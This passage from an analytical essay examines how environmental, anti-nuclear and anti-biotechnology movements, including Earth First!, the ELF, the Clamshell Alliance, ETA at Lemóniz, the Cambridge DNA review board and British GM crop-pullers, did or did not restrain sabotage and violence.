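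Roselle's change of mind is more worrying because he had signed the renunciation, which he publicly took back in late 1992. According to That Green Union Guy, he argued that the situation was too urgent and was frustrated at how little Earth First! had done to slow the logging. Spikes were no safer for mill workers than they had been in 1990. A promise that depends on how much time people think is left can fail even when nobody disputes the original reasons for it.

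### Did sabotage decline or move elsewhere?

Outside northern California and parts of Oregon, no Earth First! group formally renounced spiking, though most stopped doing it after 1990. Bari's arguments may have helped, but so may the new laws. Five western states had made spiking a felony, and Congress had made it a federal crime in 1988.

Other forms of sabotage continued, and Bari had not asked for them to stop. Bari (1994), in *Monkeywrenching*, proposed that Earth First! keep to public civil disobedience and leave "the night work to the elves in the woods". She reasoned that people who stand in front of bulldozers depend on public sympathy, while saboteurs depend on anonymity. If one group does both, loggers feel entitled to attack the blockaders, and informers can find the saboteurs by coming to public meetings. The elves were the Earth Liberation Front, or ELF, which British activists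 had formed in 1992 out of frustration with Earth First!'s strict nonviolence there. Ronnie Lee had made a similar proposal in 1981, that violent animal liberationists use another name.

Sabotage in the United States then increased. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026) counts 17 environmental and animal-rights attacks and plots against infrastructure and industry in the 1980s and 60 in the 1990s. Records are better for later decades, but that can hardly explain the whole rise.

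Blaming Bari for this would be unfair. During the 1990s, Earth First!'s journal, under a new editorial collective with more anarchists, covered arson more and more sympathetically, which drove moderates away. Many activists also believed they were losing badly, despite a fair number of small victories. The Earth First! group in Oregon's southern Willamette Valley had joined Bari in renouncing spiking, yet Eugene, the area's main city, became the centre of the decade's most destructive arson campaign. The renunciation probably hastened the end of spiking and made mass protest easier, but it evidently did little to keep people who had lost faith in mass protest from adopting a worse tactic.

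### A name anyone could use

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had the same leaderless structure as the Animal Liberation Front and a similar rule against harming people or animals. Its published guidelines, which appear in its collected communiqués, also told supporters to inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying nature and to educate the public. They expressly allowed property destruction, and any action against environmental destruction that met them could count as the ELF's. Supporters could not contact the group, so each had to act on their own judgement. This comes close to adopting the unilateralist's curse as a policy, since the person keenest to act always decides whether an action happens.

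In October 1998, ELF arsonists burned down a lodge and damaged several lifts at the ski resort in Vail, Colorado, days after the resort won permission to expand into lynx habitat. The attack caused about $12 million in damage. Other targets included car dealerships, a Forest Service office, new houses and laboratories that the attackers linked to genetic engineering.

Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists*, count 239 attacks in the United States between 1995 and 2010. They attribute 55% to the ELF and the rest to the Animal Liberation Front. They class most of the attacks as bombings, but the devices were nearly always incendiary. Deshpande and Ernst (2012), in *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States*, cite a senator as saying that the two groups did more than $110 million in damage in about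 a decade.

A few people did much of this. Chermak and colleagues linked 59 convicted offenders to offences 147 times in all, and seven of those offenders account for 65 of the links. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon Domestic Terrorism Suspect in Custody After 12 Years on the Run* attributes more than $45 million in damage between 1995 and 2001 to one network, known as the Family.

None of the 239 attacks killed anyone. The attackers generally chose empty buildings at night, so the guideline on harming life seems to have had some effect, but luck could also have played a part. If each attack had carried an independent 1% chance of killing somebody, the chance of no deaths in 239 attacks would still have been 0.99^239, or about 9%. At 2% per attack, it would have been less than 1%. The record therefore suggests that a typical attack was unlikely to kill, but the risk could still have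 been higher than any fire brigade would accept. Firefighters had to enter these buildings without knowing whether they were empty.

The guidelines were also easy to abandon. In August 2002 someone burned a Forest Service research station in Pennsylvania. In a message claiming the attack for the ELF, the writers dismissed nonviolence as a flawed ideology. They promised never to harm "innocent life" but said that where necessary they would "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun", according to the SPLC's *Environmental Faction Decides to 'Pick Up the Gun'*. No killing followed, but nobody had the authority to expel the writers or to declare that their message was not the ELF's.

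### Why the arsons stopped

The Family grew out of the radical scene in Eugene. Lacey Phillabaum, for example, had been an editor of Earth First!'s journal and had sat in trees due to be felled until police forced her out with pepper spray. In 2001 she helped burn a horticulture centre at the University of Washington. According to Eugene Weekly's *Flames of Dissent Part V* (2006), paranoia and infighting had broken up the Eugene scene by September of that year. Phillabaum moved to Virginia and wrote for a newspaper, and Stan Meyerhoff, her boyfriend and fellow arsonist, studied engineering there.

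The FBI investigated them with local and state police in Operation Backfire. Agents recruited an informant, whom Eugene Weekly described as the apparent ringleader, and began making arrests in December 2005. By the end of 2006, twelve defendants had pleaded guilty, four suspects were on the run and one had killed himself in jail. Judges imposed sentences of up to 13 years and, in sentencing, treated some of the arsons as terrorism. Critics thought this blurred the distinction between burning property and mass murder.

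START's *Law Enforcement Efforts to Counter Violent Extremism* (2012), a brief from a terrorism research centre, associates the arrests with a large reduction in the Family's activity, or an end to it. This fits poorly with the dates, because the Family's last attacks were in 2001, four years before the arrests. Its members seem to have stopped because they had fallen out and lost heart, though fear of the police probably contributed. Eugene Weekly's *Flames of Dissent PT. IV* (2006) describes federal agents arriving with a search warrant in spring 2001 to ask about the future informant.

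Disillusion in Eugene does not explain the trend in the rest of the country. Chermak and colleagues recorded 9 attacks nationally in 2002 and 28 in 2003, the most in any year. The number slipped in 2004 and 2005, then fell sharply in 2006 and stayed fairly low. The sharp fall came just after the arrests, which probably contributed to it. But the people jailed had already stopped their attacks, so any effect must have come mainly from frightening others.

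The informant probably made them more frightening. Police struggle to infiltrate cells of friends, but any friend can give evidence against the rest, and in this case several did. In Chermak and colleagues' data, 97% of convicted offenders pleaded guilty. Jim Flynn, a former editor of Earth First!'s journal, found the cooperation embarrassing and asked Eugene Weekly, "How will we recruit new people?"

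Other things changed at about the same time, including the penalties for attacks on animal businesses, which Congress increased in 2006. Humpal concedes that a deterrent effect is hard to prove. The decline may also look steeper than it was. A researcher writing in the Fletcher Security Review suspected that such datasets include too many arsons and too few acts of vandalism and minor sabotage. Even so, arson and bombing are what a movement most needs to prevent, and fear of prison is the most likely reason they became rarer after 2005. But Eugene Weekly thought that the case had also weakened Earth First! and might have discouraged lawful activists.

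### What leaders could still do

Even without Bari, the organisers of Redwood Summer could enforce a rule against property destruction because they ran the training, the camp and the stage. Participants had to accept the code, and in return they got something to do besides sabotage. The ELF had no camp from which it could expel people. Foreman had left Earth First!, but he could not recall a manual that thousands of strangers might own.

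The editors of the movement's journal did not always use their influence well. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who murdered three people with mail bombs, wrote to one editor to praise her article endorsing arson. Activists then argued over whether to print his letter. The editors could not have ordered a cell to stop, but they did not have to treat arsonists as the movement's bravest members.

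Friends may have had the best chance of stopping an attack. Chermak and colleagues found evidence that only 6% of offenders had attended movement protests, which would mean that public leaders hardly ever met them. That figure is probably too low, because it comes from news reports and court files, which often leave out a person's earlier activism. Phillabaum, at least, was well known in Eugene. Prosecutors described five secret meetings, known as the "Book Club", where people learned sabotage skills, and Eugene Weekly (2007) noted that not everyone who attended went on to commit arson. Those who didn't knew the arsonists personally and had some idea of what they might do, so they were in a better position to object than any spokesman.

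## The anti-nuclear movement: Seabrook, Wyhl and Lemóniz

The Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, deliberately used this kind of influence between friends. It let people join its illegal protests only in small groups that had prepared together. Its members were frightened too. Their founding statement called nuclear power "a mortal threat to people and the environment", and their pamphlets described one worst case after another.

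Activists from around New England founded the Alliance in July 1976, after the federal government approved the Seabrook plant despite opposition from local towns. Some came from Montague, Massachusetts, where Sam Lovejoy had toppled a weather tower at the site of another planned reactor in 1974, turned himself in and been acquitted on a technicality. At Seabrook, the Alliance chose a milder tactic. Its members walked onto the construction site and waited for the police, who arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976 and 180 three weeks later.

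### Training for arrest

For the third occupation, in April 1977, the Alliance made everyone attend a training session of five to seven hours, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986) by Downey, who observed the group's meetings for his research. In the sessions described in The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, a man and a woman who had taken part in earlier occupations led 15 to 20 recruits through discussions, songs and role play. Common Dreams (2007) adds that recruits took turns arresting each other. Each class then became an affinity group, a small team whose members look after one another during a protest and make decisions together. The groups carried enough food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days.

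The organisers also tried to avoid surprising anyone. Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* recalls that they gave their plans to the police, the National Guard and the utility company beforehand. Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action* (1977) reports that they planned to sit down outside the main gate if they found the whole site fenced, and that people with cameras were to photograph anyone who behaved provocatively. This was an angry article in a radical newspaper, and its writers belonged to an affinity group that had broken with the Alliance because the Alliance regarded cutting a fence as violence.

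About 2,000 people walked onto the site on 30 April, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Most refused bail and spent up to two weeks in National Guard armouries, meeting constantly, until the governor agreed to release them on favourable terms. About three dozen similar groups formed around the country within a year.

The occupation is weak evidence that training improves nonviolent discipline, the degree to which participants stay nonviolent during an action, even when provoked. The police let the marchers in and then arrested them, as the marchers had rehearsed, so their discipline was not tested much. The training may also have worked partly as a filter, since people inclined to violence are unlikely to sit through five hours of role play and singing first. Organisers have good reason to require training whether it changes participants or screens them, but the Alliance had no untrained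 group for comparison, so nobody can say how much the training itself changed people.

### The rally that split the Alliance

The Alliance made decisions by consensus. Members who disliked a proposal could state reservations or stand aside, but any one of them could block it on principle. Representatives carried proposals between their local groups and a Coordinating Committee. An Alliance-wide decision took at least two months.

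By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation, planned for 24 June. The state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, then offered to let the Alliance hold a legal rally on the site if it called off the occupation. Rath knew from state police spying that the Alliance's members were already arguing over whether to cut fences.

In Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, Cindy Girvani Leerer, who sat on the Coordinating Committee, writes that the committee consulted the local groups and refused Rath's offer. By her account, news reports then warned of a violent invasion by outsiders, and all but one of the local landowners who had offered their fields as gathering places withdrew. Without the fields, the organisers doubted that they could keep thousands of people in their trained groups. At an emergency meeting, the committee reversed itself and accepted the offer, with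 hardly any consultation.

The rally drew 18,000 to 20,000 people and went off without trouble. Many activists still felt betrayed, and some formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy. The committee's decision was probably right, because the neighbours feared an occupation and there was nowhere to organise one, so it could easily have gone wrong. But the decision gave the people who wanted to cut fences a second and much better grievance, because the leadership had broken the Alliance's rules. Leerer admits that the decision was undemocratic, but she thinks the Alliance was so divided that it would have fallen apart anyway.

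In January 1979 a congress of Clamshell Alliance members considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 members spent a weekend debating whether to let a 90% majority decide when consensus failed, and adopted the change by consensus. In June some members proposed cutting through the fences at Seabrook and occupying the site, wearing helmets and gas masks. Others objected that cutting fences was violent and that the equipment would provoke the police. Neither side had 90%, so the militants set up a separate Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which later adopted a 75% rule. The Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation as long as the new group sponsored it. Judi Bari of Earth First! later proposed a similar separation, leaving sabotage to the "elves".

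About 3,000 people tried to get in that October, and 400 police kept them out with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. Accounts of the day differ. The Harvard Crimson (1979) reported that the demonstrators stayed nonviolent and that police behaviour shocked even activists who had opposed the action. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former member of the Alliance's staff, describes shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks, and a public that sympathised more with the state. Both accounts can be true, since demonstrators could have pulled at the fence without hitting anyone, and could have won sympathy from other activists but not from most of the public.

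The following January the Alliance agreed to support any protest that avoided "violence against people", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*. This largely gave the militants what they had wanted on fences, but a smaller crowd of 1,500 to 1,800 still failed to get in when it tried again in May 1980.

The militants then stopped escalating. They had lost twice and had no other plan, but according to Downey they were unwilling to give up nonviolence altogether, and by early 1982 their meetings had petered out. He attributes their restraint to how they saw themselves, which is similar to the self-image-based brakes on escalation that Busher and colleagues found among animal liberationists. The explanation is plausible, though exhaustion would have led to much the same behavior.

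One Seabrook reactor began operating in 1990. The utility cancelled the other and went bankrupt. The campaign failed to stop the plant, but a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the Boston Globe that the occupation had made nuclear power a national issue (*Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, 2017).

### Why the farmers at Wyhl won

The Clamshell Alliance had taken the idea of occupation from Wyhl, a West German village near the Rhine. On 18 February 1975 about 300 people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto a reactor site there and stopped the machines. The Environment & Society Portal describes four years of earlier protests on both sides of the river, including a week-long trial occupation in Switzerland and a longer one at a lead works in Alsace. By the time they occupied Wyhl, many of the protesters had practised at other sites and knew each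 other well.

Local opposition was broad but not unanimous. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories, cites a poll in which three quarters of the local population opposed the plant, and 90,000 people signed an objection. Yet in a referendum in early 1975, 55% voted to sell the land to the utility and 43% against. Opponents complained that officials had threatened residents with expropriation if they voted no.

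Tens of thousands joined the protest at Wyhl, and the occupation lasted about ten months. The occupiers ran a "popular university" with more than sixty courses and lectures, and invited supporters of nuclear power to speak. Meanwhile, four municipalities challenged the plant in court. The state government suspended the building licence in March 1975, and early in 1976 it guaranteed that work would not restart before a final court decision. The occupiers then went home. In March 1977 a court banned construction because of faults in the design, and the plant never opened.

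Angry people are far easier to persuade to leave when they can see what they have gained. The guarantee at Wyhl gave protesters a halt to the work and a court hearing, while Rath's offer gave the Seabrook protesters a weekend on the site as the utility went on building the reactors.

### Brokdorf and Creys-Malville

Visitors from across western Europe came to Wyhl and tried to repeat the occupation at home. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, attempts to occupy reactor sites turned into pitched battles with the police. According to the Environment & Society Portal, this happened because the later protesters had copied the occupation without the years of alliance-building that came before it, and because the police had learned from Wyhl how to defend a site.

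Brokdorf's opponents had strong local support, so a lack of it does not explain the difference. Fifth Estate's *West German Protest*, a sympathetic report on the demonstration there in November 1976, says that three quarters of the inhabitants had voted against the plant and 20,000 people had signed a petition. On these figures, Brokdorf's opponents won a much larger share of the vote than Wyhl's. But the authorities went ahead despite the vote and the court cases, so people had less reason to think patience would work. Building paused that December, too late to prevent the fighting.

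The worst confrontation was on 31 July 1977 at Creys-Malville in France, the site of Superphénix, a reactor designed to produce plutonium. *Memento Malville*, a French activist history by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reports 60,000 protesters, 5,000 gendarmes and 2,500 blast grenades. The protester Vital Michalon died, two people were maimed, and about a hundred others were hurt.

French media blamed West German militants. According to a review of *Better Active than Radioactive!* in Reviews in History, hundreds of West Germans had joined the march, which would be around 1% of the crowd. That is enough people to start a fight, but they did not fire the grenades. H-France's review of the same book notes that city people from elsewhere regularly outnumbered locals at anti-nuclear protests. Wyhl also had many outsiders, but they were joining a protest that local farmers had started and whose consequences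 the farmers would have to live with. That probably restrained the outsiders more than a rule would have, just as local hunt saboteurs in Britain talked visitors out of revenge.

Policing probably mattered most to whether a confrontation happened. The occupations at Wyhl and, in 1977, at Seabrook were peaceful partly because protesters got onto the sites, and later crowds met fences and tear gas because those earlier ones had succeeded. But policing does not determine how protesters respond. At Seabrook in 1979, police used clubs and gas on a crowd, many of whom had presumably gone through the Alliance's training, and by the *Crimson*'s account the crowd did not fight back. This is better evidence for training than the 1977 occupation, but it is only one case, and American police were not firing blast grenades.

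The battle hurt the French movement. The historian Andrew Tompkins finds that the local campaign at Malville never fully recovered, and no other French site replaced it as a rallying point for the whole movement.

### ETA takes up the cause at Lemóniz

In 1972, under the Franco dictatorship, the utility Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, about 20 kilometres from Bilbao, without the required municipal licence. *El abrazo del oso* ("the bear hug") (López Romo, 2025) tells the history of the opposition using newspapers, internal documents and interviews with sixteen leading activists. The opposition began peacefully. In August 1976, nine months after Franco's death, more than 30,000 people marched near the site. Neighbourhood committees organised blackouts and refused to pay electricity bills.

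ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, had suggested in 1960 that nuclear power could make such a state self-sufficient in energy. But in June 1977 its military wing joined the opposition to nuclear power and attacked the Lemóniz site with a bomb. In December an ETA member, David Álvarez, died in an attack on the guard post there. In March 1978 a crowd that WISE's *25 Years ago* puts at over 150,000 marched against the plant. Five days later an ETA bomb killed two workers, Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra. Another bomb killed a third worker, Ángel Baños, in 1979.

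ETA then began to target specific people. In January 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that Iberduero demolish the plant within a week, and murdered him when the week was up. In May 1982 gunmen shot his successor, Ángel Pascual, in front of his son. López Romo cites a count of 246 attacks in the whole campaign, with five people murdered and fourteen injured.

The movement's organisations never publicly and collectively criticised ETA. The Anti-Nuclear Committees published admiring death notices for ETA members who blew themselves up while attacking Iberduero. After Ryan's murder, the commission of experts and activists that had started the campaign announced that it had not been formed to fight ETA. López Romo found reports of slogans praising ETA at 42 of the 72 demonstrations for which he had enough detail. In the most common one, demonstrators demanded that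 ETA use Goma 2, its usual explosive, on the plant. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although his main source was a newspaper close to ETA, which may have exaggerated such support.

Many activists disagreed in private, and some marchers shouted other slogans to drown out the pro-ETA ones. One committee member, Koldo Unceta, remembered being paralysed with fear after Ryan's death. Such fear is a good excuse for silence, since ETA was killing someone about every three days in 1980, but it does not excuse the death notices. Criticism was also possible early on. In early March 1978, before the first workers died, two neighbourhood associations publicly condemned an attack on Iberduero's offices as interference in the citizens' movement.

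People outside the movement reacted more strongly. Ryan's murder led to the first general strike against ETA, and Armstrong (2015) reports in *An Eye for an Eye* that 200,000 people gathered three days after his death.

Moderates drifted away from the movement. Sabino Ormazabal, an activist from San Sebastián, recalled that the question changed from whether people wanted Lemóniz to whether they supported ETA. The biggest marches all took place between 1976 and 1979, and López Romo thinks the murders of the engineers helped keep people at home. The murders can't be the only reason, because turnout had already fallen by 1980. Police violence may have frightened people too. In June 1979 a civil guard shot dead a 23-year-old protester, Gladys del Estal, at a peaceful sit-in in Tudela.

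### Who stopped the plant?

The plant never opened. ETA's supporters consider this a victory for violence, and they have a serious case. Staff stayed away from work for more than a year after Ryan's murder. In March 1982 the Spanish and Basque governments and Iberduero agreed that the Basque government would manage the plant, and ETA killed Pascual on the day the new public company was formed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*. The staff again refused to work. By then Iberduero had finished 96% of the first reactor and had lost over $400 million in a year, and it wanted to close the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Basque workers on nuclear plant replaced with foreign technicians* reported that both governments pressed the company to continue, and that it planned to bring in foreign technicians instead of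 closing.

Others credit the mass movement. *Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) describes an interpretation in which public rejection stopped the plant and ETA only caused delay. The marches were among the largest the Basque Country had seen, but the public was less united than the marchers believed. In a 1981 survey, 37% wanted to stop Lemóniz for good, 37% wanted it to operate, most of them with conditions, and the rest did not know or would not answer. After six years of protest, both governments still wanted to finish the plant.

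The third explanation is money and a change of government. The Socialists, who had promised to stop new nuclear plants, came to power at the end of 1982 and in 1984 halted five reactors under construction. Demand for electricity had fallen and borrowing had become expensive. Felipe González, the prime minister, later said that safety and radioactive waste had persuaded him. Three of the five reactors were in other parts of Spain, where ETA had fought no such campaign, so the government was clearly willing to abandon reactors without violence against them.

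But the same government let two other unfinished reactors, Trillo I and Vandellós II, go into service. Lemóniz's first reactor was so nearly complete that it would probably have been running before 1984 if the staff had not fled. Fernández and colleagues stress that scholars disagree on how much ETA mattered. On this evidence, the first reactor would probably have opened without the murders, but the moratorium might well have stopped the second anyway.

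A movement should not tell its members that violence never works, whatever the general statistics show, because anyone who has read about Lemóniz will stop listening. It can instead point out that at Deba, along the coast, a local commission and the town councils prevented another nuclear plant without hurting anybody, though they had the advantage of acting before building began. ETA needed five years and about 250 attacks, and it could draw on an organisation that was already killing dozens of people a year for other reasons. A lone arsonist has no such organisation. ETA's bombs also hit people it had not meant to hit, including a child, Alberto Muñagorri, who was maimed when he kicked a rucksack outside an Iberduero building in June 1982.

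Winning also made ETA's supporters more confident that killing works. ETA went on to attack a motorway project, whose builders changed the route, and in 2008 it murdered Inaxio Uria, whose company was working on a high-speed railway. Iñaki Gil de San Vicente, a member of the Anti-Nuclear Committees, defended the attacks at Lemóniz as a lesser evil than a disaster lasting thousands of years. That argument can justify almost any number of murders, and someone who fears extinction could make the same argument with even higher stakes.

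### Small groups, vetoes and emergency decisions

Affinity groups make it harder to do something reckless in a crowd, because a person's companions know her and will have to deal with the consequences. But friends can also talk each other into something worse. The group that broke with the Clamshell Alliance over fence-cutting was an affinity group too, and an arson cell is similar in form. The Alliance's groups showed restraint because they had all accepted the same rules in training and had told the police what they were going to do.

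Consensus reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one person can stop an action. If each of 150 people at a congress has an independent 1% chance of blocking a proposal, it passes with probability 0.99^150, or about 22%, even though nearly everyone supports it. With 5,000 people, it would almost never pass. Consensus is a good way to keep a movement from officially adopting a dangerous tactic, and it did keep the Clamshell Alliance from organising a fence-cutting itself. But the veto also blocked peaceful plans that might have kept the militants busy, and it could not restrain them once they left.

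A movement could make riskier tactics hard to approve and easy to call off. Leaders sometimes have to decide within days, and the leaders' failure to speak out against ETA at Lemóniz did more harm than the Coordinating Committee's haste did at Seabrook. If the Alliance's members had agreed in advance that the committee could cancel an illegal protest in an emergency, but never authorise one, the committee could have accepted Rath's offer without breaking the rules. The militants might still have left, but they would have had to do so because they disagreed about cutting fences, not because the committee had acted undemocratically.

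## Opposition to biotechnology: a citizens' board and destroyed crops

In July 1976, the month activists founded the Clamshell Alliance, worried people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, got much further by asking their city council to act. The council halted the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, and then had a panel of residents study whether the work was safe enough to continue.

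The alarm had started with scientists. In 1974, molecular biologists suspended some of their experiments because they feared they might create dangerous microbes. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on how to resume. They graded experiments by risk and matched each grade to a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a maximum-security one. Biological containment meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines on this scheme, but the guidelines bound only research the NIH funded.

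Many scientists were proud of Asilomar. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, had written to the participants that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. On the other side, the geneticist James Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Paul Berg, who had helped lead the effort, found its political aftermath "nightmarish and disastrous".

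King's objection seems the strongest of these. The rules may have been sensible, but the people who wrote them wanted to get back to work, and the neighbours could not tell how much that had influenced the rules.

### The mayor's hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a Boston weekly ran the cover story "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem.

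Vellucci called two hearings, which ran past midnight. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast that includes recordings of the hearings, he asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly do. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose research was at stake, replied that no such experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked Ptashne what he would do if one did.

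The mayor wanted a two-year ban. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards. With extensions, the moratorium lasted about seven months.

### Nine residents and a hundred hours of evidence

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board and explained in the City of Cambridge's memo (1976) on its membership why he had rejected two obvious designs. A board with supporters, opponents and a few neutral members would have spent its time fighting over the neutral ones. A board of experts would have been hard to fill, because the experts were the ones having the dispute and most had already made up their minds.

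He appointed nine residents instead. They included the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a former mayor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. None did laboratory research. At least one, Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University, already had views on the issue, since he was close to Science for the People.

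Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Its members could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans, and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. They met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours hearing evidence and deliberating. Cambridge Day (2026) compares the board to a jury that heard both sides, and adds that the scientists who favoured the research argued their case better.

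In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Experiments at that level would have to use an especially weak strain of bacteria, and laboratories would have to monitor workers' health and check whether organisms escaped. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge also required safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' biohazard committees.

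The council made these recommendations law in February. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance, but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research. The ordinance prohibited P4 work and set up a permanent five-member committee to oversee the rest. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it also applied to privately funded research.

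### Did the board merely approve the research?

A sceptic could say that the residents simply agreed with the scientists after about five months. They also left out many people's deepest objections, such as some critics' fears of human cloning, the patenting of life, or the mixing of species that evolution had kept apart. The board's report called such "philosophical issues" beyond its charge. Sullivan had settled much of the outcome when he asked about public health, because a panel allowed to consider only safety will probably approve anything that looks safe.

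But the board could have recommended a ban, and the city had the legal power to impose one. Scientists did not think they had received a rubber stamp. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." While Harvard's laboratory was under construction, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or further away.

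The best evidence in the board's favour is how the losing side reacted. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, opposed the research before and after the report, but he told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, also praised the board, although he thought its conditions for P3 work were strict enough for P4. People can more easily accept a decision they dislike when those making it have listened to them for months and could have agreed with them. The activists at Seabrook had no such experience with the agency that licensed the reactors.

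### The process or the evidence?

The feared harms did not appear. Biologists developed bacteria that would die outside a laboratory, and some of the experiments thought to be risky gave reassuring results when tested at Fort Detrick, a high-security site. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that Harvard never used its new recombinant DNA laboratory. Fifty years later, no known public health crisis has been linked to this research. Most of the alarm would probably have faded for that reason even without a board in Cambridge.

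Comparing Cambridge with its neighbours is a rough way to separate the two. In early 1981, a new company called the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge. The reassuring evidence was just as available in Somerville, but the city had never held hearings of this kind. About 200 residents turned up, and one alderman reminded the scientists that their own profession had been frightened five years earlier and asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The company gave up on the site, then met hundreds of suspicious residents in the Mission Hill area of Boston, and in 1982 moved to Cambridge.

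Some people in Cambridge were afraid too. When the biotechnology company Biogen proposed a laboratory there in 1980, a former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". This time the city had rules and a committee to revise them. Biogen agreed to inspections, health monitoring and sterilising its waste on site, and the council passed a new ordinance by eight votes to one. In 1982, a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Nobody came to oppose the company's expansion at a hearing the same year.

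Money had also changed people's minds. Cambridge had lost much of its industry, and a 1980 state law limited its property taxes. Before one public hearing, Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in the city. So we cannot tell from the comparison with Somerville how much the board contributed. The comparison does suggest that good evidence calms people slowly when they have had no part in examining it.

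Companies came to like the arrangement. One Biogen executive preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because the city had already been through its dispute over biotechnology. Feldman and Lowe's *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) argues that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country ended up anchoring the industry there. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) contends that residents now feel protected and complain mostly about noise, light and parking, while fear still drives debates in outlying towns. The department helps run the system, so it isn't a neutral judge, but such ordinary complaints are a good sign that fear has eased in Cambridge.

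The Cambridge board gave frightened people somewhere to take their fears during the years before the evidence came in. It can't be credited with preventing sabotage, since nothing suggests that anyone in Cambridge was planning to sabotage a laboratory. Such a board works best for dangers that scientists can test on a small scale. Years without an accident are much less reassuring to someone who fears a catastrophe that can happen only once.

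The scientists' own warning did them lasting harm. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day that residents took the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." Scientists therefore have reason to explain a pause carefully while still being open about any danger they believe in.

### Pulling up crops in daylight

Twenty years later, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain had no body like the Cambridge board. Both main farming unions and most policymakers in Britain and France favoured the technology, but most of the public disliked it. *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2012) compares how activists in the two countries destroyed crops.

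In July 1998, six British activists launched genetiX snowball by publicly pulling up plants at a trial run by the biotechnology company Monsanto. The group's handbook, *Making a commitment*, contains an unusually detailed pledge. Each person would remove at most 100 plants, in daylight, on certain weekends. They would write to the farmer beforehand, carry no weapons, give the police a signed statement and accept the consequences. The handbook rules out fire and herbicides, and calls for treating people respectfully, partly because of "the possibility that we are wrong".

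These rules deal with several problems in the unilateralist's curse. The letter gives someone a chance to object before the action, and the limit on plants keeps any mistake small. Destroying even 100 of a farmer's plants is a crime against someone who may have done nothing wrong, but it's hard to imagine a person moving from this to a firebombing without noticing that she had broken the pledge.

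About 1,000 people pledged to take part in the campaign, but very few did. Monsanto sought injunctions covering all 70 of its listed British sites, and the campaign got stuck in court. Some radicals despised the campaign's politeness. The Leeds branch of Earth First! dismissed it as "souped up civil disobedience" because it asked the government for a five-year moratorium instead of rejecting the government altogether.

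Most British crop destruction happened secretly at night. Activists reportedly damaged 40 small trial sites in 1998 and another 70 in 1999. Police made few arrests for the night raids. In England and Wales, courts convicted crop-pullers in only two cases, both for open actions, and imposed small fines. As with the Animal Liberation Leagues, the activists who acted openly were punished most.

The secret raiders nevertheless attacked only plants, probably in part because they thought of themselves as gardeners rather than guerrillas. They issued jokey press releases, one supposedly from aliens, and credited a night of coordinated raids to "Ambridge Against Genetics", after the village in a BBC radio soap opera. Doherty and Hayes think this playfulness came from earlier peace and anti-roads protests, and that activists also worried about losing public support.

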